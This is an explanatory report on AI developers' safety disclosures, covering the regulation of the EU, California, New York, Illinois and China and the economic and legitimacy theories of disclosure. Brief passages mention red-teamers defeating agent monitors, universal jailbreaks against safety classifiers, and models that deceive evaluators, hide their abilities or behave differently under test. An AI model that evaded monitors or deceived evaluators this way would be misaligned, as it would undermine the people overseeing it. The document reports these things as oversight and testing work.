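# Why AI developers publish safety information, and for whom: the influence of ownership, foreign markets, the state and regulation

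## What safety disclosure is, who receives it and what the law requires

Safety disclosure is information that an AI developer gives to someone outside the company about a model's risks, tests or safeguards, or about the company's safety procedures. Developers of large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, differ a good deal in how much they disclose. Some publish a long technical document on the day they release a model, including results from tests of whether the model can help someone hack a network or build a biological weapon. Others release a model with a page of benchmark scores and no safety information.

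Developers also differ in whom they tell. They may disclose safety information to the public, customers, a regulator, outside evaluators, investors or a foreign government. A company that publishes little may still send a good deal to an agency that keeps it confidential, so it is risky to judge a company's openness from its website alone.

Much of the public material began as voluntary disclosure, meaning that no binding rule required the developer to publish it at the time. Whether a disclosure is voluntary therefore depends on both the developer and the date. For example, two companies with equally large models can publish the same test results in the same week, one by choice and the other because its revenue puts it under a California statute.

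### The documents

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a particular model. It reports the model's capabilities, limitations and safety test results.

A safety framework is a standing company policy that applies to models that do not exist yet. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the developer defines thresholds of dangerous capability, commits to tests to establish whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what happens if it has. Zhu counts twelve developers that published such a policy after the Seoul summit of May 2024, where companies promised to do so in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier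 AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, each with a date from 2025 and all but xAI's with a version number. Developers rewrite these policies. Anthropic's was at version 2.2 on that list, and Zhu's corpus already includes version 3.1.

A developer can also have more than one framework. Anthropic maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Zhu, the framework's promise to explain material updates within thirty days follows the Californian statute almost word for word. Anthropic's changelog describes four versions of the framework between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three texts, so readers cannot check the changes it reports.

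An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model) or a model that escaped its developer's control. It may be a public post or a confidential notice to an agency. Filings with regulators include risk assessments, technical documentation and, in some places, the names of a company's owners. A company that sells shares on a stock exchange has to describe its material risks to investors in a prospectus and in annual reports that anyone can read, whereas a private company can brief its investors in confidence.

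### One model, several readers

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a 2026 model with unusually strong hacking abilities, as one of its examples. Before Anthropic released Mythos, the public could read detailed benchmark results and learn of its jump in cyber capability. Anthropic also stated publicly that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and that staff reported a mean fourfold gain in productivity from the preview version. Anthropic's general rules on which capabilities count as dangerous are in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

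Developers can give outside evaluators deeper access to their materials and systems. Charnock and colleagues report that, separately from the Mythos launch, Anthropic gave internal materials to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and answered its written and spoken questions about the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have had similar access. Anthropic and OpenAI let them work with non-public versions of the classifiers that screen out dangerous requests. The testers found universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many topics), and the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

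Disclosures to regulators are harder for the public to see. California requires a large developer to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. Anthropic's compliance framework suggests that the company considers itself covered. If it has assessed the internal use of Mythos, a summary should exist, but the statute exempts these summaries from public records requests.

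Charnock and colleagues defend this layering, arguing that developers can give the public high-level summaries and share sensitive details only with regulators and trusted third parties, because facts such as the share of computing power a company uses for its own research could help competitors. That seems right, but outsiders then have to trust that the summary is complete.

### Testing, and disclosing the tests

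Discussions of safety disclosure often run together four different things:

1. The developer tests a model.
2. The developer discloses that it ran tests.
3. The developer discloses the results.
4. The developer discloses the results before launch, or at launch.

"We evaluated this model for biological risk" is an example of the second. The reader learns that the developer ran an evaluation, but not how the model did. A score on a named test, with a comparison to human experts, is an example of the third. Timing also matters, because results published two months after launch may interest researchers but come too late for a customer deciding whether to use the model on launch day.

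The number of safety disclosures counted depends heavily on how disclosure is defined. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and counted a disclosure only where it found a specific result for a named model. The Indian Express reported that 31 releases met that standard, nine of them by launch. The count could have been higher if SemiAnalysis had also accepted general claims that a developer had safety-trained or evaluated a model.

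None of these figures measures testing. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases, but the report notes that the companies could have tested in private. A developer that disclosed nothing may have run no tests, run tests that went well but that nobody thought worth writing up, or run tests that went badly. A published result also does not show that the test was hard or that the developer published all its results.

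### Duties to publish and duties to report

Binding rules now require some safety disclosure. The table lists the main rules as of late 2026, including two American laws that take effect in January 2027, and separates what a developer must publish from what it must send to an authority.

| Law | Dates | Developers covered | Publish | Report to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties for the most advanced | Summary of training content | Notice of the most advanced models; serious incidents |
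| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; report with each new model | Risk from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, with 72 hours for incidents; names of owners |
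| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds | As in California, plus an outside audit | Risk from internal use; incidents within 72 hours; names of owners |
| China's generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Public-facing services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | No model risk assessment | Security assessment; algorithm filing |

#### The European Union

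Under the EU's rules, developers disclose safety information mainly to the regulator. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires these providers to evaluate their models, but the EU does not require them to publish the full results.

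New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall started a year later, to give providers time to adjust.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice. Those that sign can show that they meet the Act by following the Code, while those that don't must show this some other way. Signatories promise to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Their promise to publish is weaker, since they release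 shortened versions of their frameworks and model reports "as necessary", according to the summary on LexBlog.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not listed.

#### California

California puts more weight on publication. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statutory text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations,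 including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both definitions apply regardless of where the company has its headquarters.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses, among other items. A large developer must add to this report summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information is enough. The statute leaves the choice of tests largely to the company, because the summaries cover the assessments it conducts under its own framework. A developer with an undemanding framework will therefore have less to summarise.

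The law's definitions limit what it covers. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of one of three kinds: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control. Fraud, bias and harm to users' mental health mostly fall outside this definition. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury or leads to a catastrophe in some other way. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring can be reportable even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic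 risk.

Developers may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, although they also have a duty to publish.

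#### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois borrowed most of this text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can add publication requirements by regulation, without a new statute, and this power could matter more than the other changes.

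Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor each year from 2028, give it the unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, not whether its models are safe.

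The Illinois clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it presumably applies from January 2027. The risk summaries in those reports depend on the framework, which does not become compulsory until a year later. This gap should make little difference to companies that California law already covers.

#### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. These are reports to the state, and what officials ask for in practice may differ from the wording. According to The Indian Express's summary, SemiAnalysis concluded that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess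 or publish risks according to a model's capabilities. China's AI Safety Governance Framework names dangers such as models that deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, but it imposes no mandatory duties based on capability.

A Chinese and an American developer can therefore both comply fully with their own country's rules and still leave very different public records. Comparisons of how willing the companies are to disclose safety information have to account for this, particularly for models released after January 2026.

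### Possible explanations

Law is one possible explanation for the differences between developers. Regulatory pressure includes both existing duties and the credible prospect of new ones, because a company may publish early to try to shape or avoid a rule. Companies' practices can also influence the law. In SB 53, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, and that a mandate was needed because the quality of the reporting was uneven. Since the practice came before the law, the existence of a framework in 2026 is weak evidence that the law produced it. Comparisons over time are needed to show whether its content changed.

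Foreign exposure means dependence on customers, investors, stock exchanges, partners or researchers outside the home country. Meta has a very large European business but has not signed the Code of Practice, which hints that exposure alone does not determine whether a developer publishes safety information.

State ties are state ownership, state funding, political appointments or dependence on official approval. A company may have one of these without the others, and a government grant need not affect what it publishes in the same way as a launch permit. A company can also have both state ties and foreign exposure, for example if it takes money from a public fund at home and sells most of its services abroad.

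Ownership concerns who holds the shares and who controls the votes. The table gives one example of each main type. The last column shows how New York's ownership rule would apply to each company, assuming it meets the Act's thresholds.

| Type of ownership | Example | Owners that New York would require it to name |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company with many shareholders | Microsoft | Holders of 50% or more, so probably none |
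| Listed company under a founder's voting control | Meta | Holders of 50% or more; the treatment of voting control is unclear |
| Private company under a nonprofit foundation | OpenAI | Holders of 5% or more, now and in the past five years |
| Private company under its founder's control | DeepSeek | Holders of 5% or more, now and in the past five years |
| State research body | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Perhaps none, since the Act defines developers as nongovernmental |

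These descriptions are general, and several developers have listed or merged during 2026, so a company's latest filing is a better guide to its position on a given date. The new state laws should improve the record for private companies. From January 2027, large frontier developers must have a current ownership statement on file to operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Both states will publish the names of the companies that have filed, but not their contact details. Neither statute makes clear whether the public will also see the owners' names.

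## Economic models of when a firm discloses or stays silent

Economists have long studied a simpler form of this problem, in which a seller knows how good its product is, buyers do not, and the seller decides whether to show them proof. Two papers from 1981 found that, under certain conditions, every seller except the worst will disclose, even if no law requires it. In practice, firms often stay silent, and so do AI developers. Later work therefore looks for the condition that fails, and the answer affects who should be expected to publish safety information.

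### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can therefore do no better than print the true number.

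The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose many developers have each tested an AI model, the results are spread evenly between 0 (least safe) and 1 (safest), and customers pay more for a model they think is safer.

1. If no developer publishes, customers rate every model at the average, 0.5. Any developer with a result above 0.5 gains by publishing it.
2. Once those developers have published, the silent ones all have results between 0 and 0.5, so customers lower their rating of a silent developer's model to 0.25.
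3. Developers with results between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing, and the rating for silence falls to 0.125.
4. This continues until only a developer with a result of 0 has no reason to publish.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's notes for a Stanford course, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, prove that it cannot stop halfway. The average result among silent developers is always lower than the best result among them, so the developer with the best result always does better by disclosing it.

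Grossman's result needs neither competition nor reputation, because his seller is a monopolist with no repeat customers. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion with a salesman who knows several facts about his product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Milgrom explicitly adds a demanding condition that buyers must be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something.

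### Proprietary cost

Unravelling also requires disclosure to be free. A firm's proprietary cost is what it loses when rivals, litigants or attackers use what it discloses. Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument in 1983. In the version that Smith teaches, x is the firm's quality, c is the cost and T is the threshold above which the firm discloses:

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

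The left side is what a firm exactly at the threshold receives if it discloses, which is its true value minus the cost. The right side is what it receives if it stays silent, which is the average quality of all firms at or below the threshold. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is T/2, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and 80% of firms disclose. If it costs 0.3, the threshold is 0.6 and 40% disclose. At 0.5 or more, no firm discloses, because even one with a perfect result gains nothing from publishing it. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of a bad result than in Grossman's example. When the cost is 0.3, some silent firms have results above the market average.

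Disclosure depends on the cost relative to how much the audience cares about the result. If the difference between the worst and best results is worth v to the audience, instead of 1, the share of firms that disclose is 1 − 2c/v. With a cost of 0.1, halving v from 1 to 0.5 reduces disclosure from 80% to 60%. A developer whose customers choose mainly on price and speed may therefore stay silent to avoid even a small cost.

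Disclosure does not change the average price that firms receive, so they would be better off if they could all commit to silence. If disclosing costs 0.1, firms lose an average of 0.08 each. But Smith points out that society may benefit from the firm's loss. If a rival copies a safeguard that a developer has described, the developer loses an advantage, but the rival's users are safer.

Charnock and colleagues describe several drawbacks of disclosure for AI developers. Details about a company's internal models could reveal a new training run to competitors long before the model's release, or show how the company uses AI in its own research. Information about safeguards could help attackers evade them, and an admission that AI agents work with little human oversight could attract regulators' attention. Some tests are also expensive to run reliably.

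These costs probably vary with the result. A detailed report is of little use to an attacker if the model is weak, but could be dangerous if the model is very capable. Verrecchia leaves out this variation by assuming a fixed cost, an assumption Smith calls a common target of criticism. If the cost rises with capability, the developers whose models most need outside scrutiny may also have the strongest reasons to withhold details.

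### Uncertainty about whether the firm has the information

Firms may stay silent even when disclosure has no proprietary cost. In the model in Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), managers can withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings, because investors cannot be sure that a manager has any information to release. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops this explanation. Only some managers disclose, because investors cannot distinguish a manager who has no information from one who is withholding bad news.

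For AI, let p be the probability that a developer has tested its model, and suppose that disclosure is free. Developers that have tested publish any result above a threshold T. The silent group then has two parts:

- developers that have not tested, a share of 1 − p, with an average quality of 0.5;
- developers that have tested and found a result below T, a share of pT, with an average quality of T/2.

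A developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so its result must equal the average quality of the silent group:

T = [(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The threshold is about 0.41 when p is 0.5 and about 0.24 when p is 0.9. The table gives two more figures from the same formula.

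| Probability that a developer has tested | Share of tested developers that withhold the result | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9% | 10% | 90% |

Silence hurts a developer less when outsiders cannot tell whether it ran any tests. If half of developers test their models, customers rate a silent developer's model at 0.41, even if its test result was close to 0. The rating falls to 0.24 if 90% test.

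The last column is relevant to counts of releases without safety disclosures, such as the 813 for which SemiAnalysis found none. In this model, working out how many silent developers are hiding a bad result requires an estimate of how many ran tests. A company that publishes a safety framework promising tests makes its later silence more suspicious, which gives it a reason to keep the framework vague.

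Kwon's paper describes one way to detect that a firm withheld information. If investors learn bad news from another source and the manager then releases information showing that things are not as bad as they feared, the manager may well have had that information all along. A developer is in the same position when it responds to an outside researcher's jailbreak with internal test results that are months old.

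The model has an important gap when applied to AI. In the model, p is a matter of luck, but developers choose whether to test and how much effort to put into it. If staying silent does little harm when outsiders don't know whether tests took place, a developer that fears the results may prefer not to run them.

Smith suggests a rough way to choose between the two explanations. When managers clearly have the information, as when firms redact contracts they must file with the American securities regulator, cost is the more likely reason for silence. Uncertainty is more plausible for drug trials, because their results arrive at unpredictable times. By this reasoning, cost better explains silence from a large developer with a well-known testing team, while uncertainty better explains it from a small company that has never mentioned testing.

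Smith shows that, when quality follows a normal distribution, the probability of disclosure in Dye's model does not depend on average quality. Customers expect more of a firm that they know to be good, so its quality must be higher before it discloses. A developer with an established reputation for safety should therefore be no more likely to publish than one without it. If scorecards find otherwise, Dye's model does not explain the difference.

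### Several audiences

Both models have a single audience, but a published safety result reaches many readers with different interests. Evidence that a safeguard blocks almost all dangerous requests may reassure a regulator, while examples of the requests that got through may help an attacker. A jump in hacking ability makes an AI model easier to sell to security companies but also alerts governments to a risk.

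In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) study claims that a speaker can make freely and nobody can check. They show that a second audience can make the speaker either more honest or less honest with the first. An example with invented numbers shows how honesty can improve. A developer describes an unreleased model as strong or weak. If its audience believes the model is strong, regulation costs the developer 2. Investors' enthusiasm is worth 3 if the model really is strong, but only 1 if it is weak, because they will find out after launch.

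In private, the developer would tell investors that the model is strong and regulators that it is weak, whatever the truth, so neither group should believe it. In public, it has to tell both groups the same thing. A public claim that the model is strong is believable because a developer with a strong model gains 3 − 2 = 1 by making it, while one with a weak model would lose 1.

Conversely, a developer might describe a flaw frankly to a regulator but say nothing if attackers could read the description. In 1993, Paul Newman and Richard Sansing modelled a related conflict, in which a firm wants to inform its investors without helping a potential competitor. The firm may make deliberately vague statements as a result. "Below our high-risk threshold" is one such statement, because it tells the regulator the conclusion without revealing the score to rivals.

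Developers can often choose who receives the details. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) write in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* that research on disclosure has neglected this choice. Confidential reports reduce the proprietary cost but, as Charnock and colleagues concede, regulators may still find a company's practices concerning, so a developer has a reason to hold back an alarming result. Confidentiality also removes the discipline in the example above, since a developer that briefs investors and regulators separately can tell each group whatever suits the developer.

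### Predictions for AI developers

In these models, foreign exposure can raise or lower disclosure. Foreign customers who care about safety increase v, the value of a good result, but foreign rivals and litigants increase c, the cost of publishing it. If c is 0.3 and v is 1, 40% of firms disclose. If foreign sales double v, disclosure rises to 70%, but if they double c as well, it stays at 40%. Exposure should therefore affect disclosure most where the foreign audience asks for safety evidence, as a bank buying software might, and little where it only supplies capital or staff.

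The predictions about competition are even less settled. According to Smith, much depends on whether good news for a firm is also good news for its rivals. A firm wants to publish news of a technique that rivals can't copy because it may discourage them, whereas news of strong demand attracts them. In a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton, an established firm discloses everything if a competitor will probably enter the market anyway, but may withhold good news if the competitor's decision depends on it. In Wagenhofer's model from the same year, the firm discloses only middling results in some outcomes.

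Darrough's later work on two existing producers shows that these predictions depend on how firms compete. If firms compete by setting output, they prefer to keep information about demand secret and to reveal their costs, but if they compete by setting prices, both preferences reverse. Smith concludes that such models are hard to test because their predictions are so sensitive to assumptions. A finding that developers in crowded markets publish more, or less, would therefore be weak evidence for or against the theory.

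Darrough also describes a case in which each firm prefers to keep its information private, but both gain from an agreement to exchange it, provided that their products are not close substitutes. Similar reasoning might help explain why competitors join the Frontier Model Forum, an association for frontier AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. However, the founders' products are fairly close substitutes, so the case applies to them only imperfectly.

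With open weights, anyone can download a model's parameters and test it. The cost model suggests that this reduces disclosure, because outsiders' tests leave the developer less to reveal. Other models suggest the opposite. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that the disclosure threshold falls as investors become more likely to be informed. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, find that more public information can make voluntary disclosure more likely even when disclosure is costly. It is unclear from these models which effect is larger for AI. Open developers also have a particular reason to withhold bad results, because they can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded or force users to install a fix.

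Grossman argued that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing if disclosure is free, because firms will disclose anyway. Such a law may even do harm, since sellers who fear lawsuits will give buyers too much irrelevant detail. But he warned readers to treat this conclusion "with extreme caution", since the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. He also accepted that a duty to disclose appears to help when buyers do not know what to ask. Many AI customers are in this position, and few of them would think to ask whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

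Dye's model points to a narrower rule, a duty to test. If the public knows that developers comply with it, p rises to 1, and unravelling should then lead them to disclose their results. The EU's duty to evaluate the most advanced models comes close to this. If a provider covered by it still publishes nothing, outsiders can largely rule out ignorance as the explanation. The remaining explanations are the cost of disclosure or an audience that does not react to silence.

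Requiring developers to publish tests but not to run them could backfire, because it penalises those that look for problems. California's framework requirement reduces this risk, though companies still choose most of their own tests.

### Can the audience check and understand the information?

All the unravelling models assume that firms may leave things out but not lie. Grossman's standard example is the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can check after the sale, whereas nobody can easily verify a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Safety disclosures include both kinds of claim. Outsiders can often repeat a published test on an open-weight model, but they can't easily check a score from a private test of a closed one, and the score may depend on how hard the testers tried. A statement that a company takes safety seriously is closer to the doctor's claim. If customers believe such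 statements, a developer with a poor result can make them as easily as one with a good result, and the pressure to publish evidence disappears.

Grossman proposes warranties as a substitute for disclosure when quality is hard to prove. If a seller fully compensates buyers whenever the product fails, buyers don't need to know how reliable it is. This could work for some AI harms, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files, but not for catastrophic risks, because no company could pay the compensation.

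The audience also has to understand what it reads. Dutta and Trueman (2002) consider a manager who can prove facts but not what they imply for the firm's value, and so can't be sure how investors will interpret them. AI developers often face this problem. A 97% refusal rate on dangerous requests could look excellent or alarming, depending on how difficult the requests were and what happened in the other 3%.

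Long documents also raise the problem of selective disclosure, which is the publication of favourable facts without the unfavourable ones of the same kind. It requires no false statement. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. This buyer is sceptical and assumes that the missing facts are no better than the worst one reported, but a less careful reader would take the selection as typical.

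The main result is also weaker if customers ignore silence. Suppose they continue to rate silent developers at 0.5. Then only developers with results above 0.5 will publish, even if disclosure is free. If disclosure costs 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.6, so 40% publish instead of the 80% in Verrecchia's model. Most chatbot users probably resemble these customers more than Grossman's. The models are more useful for large corporate buyers, investors and regulators, who are more likely to notice a missing result and ask about it.

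Firms often publish bad news, although the models predict that they will hide it. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that standard models cannot explain how often managers issue unfavourable forecasts. The managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out later. AI developers that publish unflattering test results may have the same motives, or may want legitimacy, the general belief that their conduct is proper.

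## Legitimacy and audience accounts of corporate reporting

In the economic models, a developer publishes a test result if doing so raises the price that customers will pay. Sociologists who study organisations assume that a company also depends on permits, staff, partners and a tolerant public, and that people can withdraw their support if they come to think it behaves improperly. A safety report may therefore be worth publishing even if it brings in no sales.

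There are several accounts of corporate reporting, and a hypothetical example helps to distinguish them. An AI developer publishes a sixty-page safety report for a new model, and three audiences read it. The regulator in the developer's home country can block the model's launch. A foreign bank can turn down a contract for 20,000 users. University researchers can decline to work for the company, or can publish ways around its safeguards.

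### Three kinds of legitimacy

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy if its audience supports it out of self-interest, moral legitimacy if the audience approves of its conduct, and cognitive legitimacy if people find it easy to understand and take it for granted.

The bank's approval is mostly pragmatic. It wants to know whether the model will leak client data, and a chapter on biological weapons is of little use to it. The researchers are more likely to ask whether the developer tested honestly and admitted its failures, which is a moral question. The regulator may care about both, but a busy official may only check that the document looks like a safety report, with the usual thresholds and table of tests. This cognitive legitimacy is probably the easiest kind to obtain with an empty document, because readers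 rarely question a familiar format. The bank has more reason to read closely, since a leak would cost it money.

Suchman also distinguishes strategies for gaining, maintaining and repairing legitimacy. A new developer has to convince the bank that it is a serious supplier, while one whose model has just helped a thief has to explain what went wrong. The same company might write very different reports in these two situations, even if its model were equally safe in both.

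### Disclosure after a threat

Accounting researchers used this idea to predict when firms report. In legitimacy theory, society allows a company to operate as long as its conduct stays within accepted bounds. If an event suggests that the company has crossed those bounds, the company publishes information to restore its standing.

Companies may also disclose more after an event that was not their fault. In *Intra-industry environmental disclosures in response to the Alaskan oil spill* (1992), Dennis Patten studied the annual reports of oil companies other than Exxon after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. According to *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016), these companies disclosed significantly more about the environment after the spill. The size of the increase was related to how large the company was and whether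 it owned part of Alyeska, the consortium that ran the Alaskan pipeline. Craig Deegan, another leading writer on legitimacy theory, and his co-authors later found a similar pattern in Australia.

Suppose one AI developer's model helps criminals shut down a hospital. A second developer's home regulator considers suspending launches, the board of a bank that uses the second developer's model asks whether it is any safer, and researchers start probing every model on the market. Legitimacy theory predicts that the second developer will publish more about its safeguards, even though its own model has not changed.

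An economic model could predict the same timing, because customers would care more about safety after the attack. The content of the new disclosures is better evidence of which explanation is right. Under the economic model, developers with good test results should publish them, whereas a company can defend its legitimacy with only statements about its values and the size of its safety team. A report limited to such statements is likely to be symbolic.

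A threat to a company's legitimacy can also change what the company does. *Mandatory environmental disclosures in a legitimacy theory context* examines American oil refiners that had to disclose legal sanctions against them. Companies that disclosed more sanctions went on to commit fewer violations, which the study interprets as an effort by managers to protect legitimacy. However, companies often do better after an unusually bad year anyway, which could also explain the result.

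### The audience a company depends on

Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a theory of stakeholder salience in 1997 to explain whose demands managers attend to. In their theory, managers give the most attention to groups that have power over the company, a legitimate claim on it and an urgent request, and less to groups that have only one or two of these. A bank has all three while it is negotiating a contract with an AI developer. Researchers may have an equally legitimate claim, but they have little power unless the developer wants to hire them. A regulator always has power, but its questions may become urgent only before a launch.

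If managers behave this way, a company should fit the form, language and channel of each disclosure to the audience it depends on. The developer would send the regulator a filing in the home language on the agency's template. It would answer the bank's questionnaire in English under a confidentiality agreement, and it might give researchers a technical paper with the test prompts. Foreign sales could therefore lead a developer to disclose more without publishing more on its website.

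Doshi, Dowell and Toffel list regulators, communities, customers, competitors and shareholders among the groups that earlier studies found to pressure firms over the environment. Boston College's *Shareholder actions and regulation focused on industry peers* reports that shareholder resolutions and the threat of state regulation led firms to disclose environmental information, and that this pressure could work even when it targeted other companies in the industry.

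A company can also affect how much attention it gets. *Strategic posture, financial performance and environmental disclosure* tests an older theory of stakeholder power on annual reports after a major mining accident, and links disclosure to how actively a company publicized itself through press releases.

*Legitimacy and the Internet* (Patten and Crampton, 2003) compared the websites and annual reports of 62 American firms. The websites added some new environmental information but contained relatively little that was negative. The AI equivalent would be a developer that describes its safeguards on its website and how they might fail in its share prospectus.

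A disclosure is most likely to be symbolic when a powerful audience asks for a document but does not check it. If a bank's purchasing department only needs a "yes" beside "Does the supplier test for bias?", an AI developer has little reason to provide more, but it could lose the contract over a vague answer if the bank runs its own tests.

### Imitation

Companies may also publish similar documents because they copy each other or respond to the same pressures. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes coercive, mimetic and normative processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. *Institutional Isomorphism*, an episode of the Talking About Organizations podcast on the article, attributes these processes to regulation, the need to reduce uncertainty and professional norms.

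All three could shape the safety report in the example:

- **Coercive pressure:** The regulator can block the launch, so the developer uses the headings that the regulator prescribes. Anthropic's compliance framework, with its near-copy of a clause from Californian law, is a real case.
- **Mimetic pressure:** The developer does not know what a good test for biological risk looks like, so it copies one from a respected rival. The bank may find this reassuring because it has seen the same test in other suppliers' reports.
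- **Normative pressure:** The developer's safety staff trained in the same research groups as their counterparts elsewhere and expect a report to cover the same topics. Researchers can withhold professional respect from a company that ignores these standards.

If developers imitate their peers, they should publish similar documents even when their risks differ. A small developer might adopt a threshold for models that automate AI research, even though its own model can barely write a working program. The document is likely to be symbolic if the developer copies the headings but cannot run the tests.

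Similarity between companies' reports is weak evidence on its own that they imitate each other. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, used language models to classify climate statements by 828 companies listed in the United States. They found similar styles across sectors and company sizes, and attributed this to imitation. But the companies were all subject to the same national rules, which could also explain the similarity. The method also labelled a whole report "specific" if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs were specific, so two quite different reports could receive the same label.

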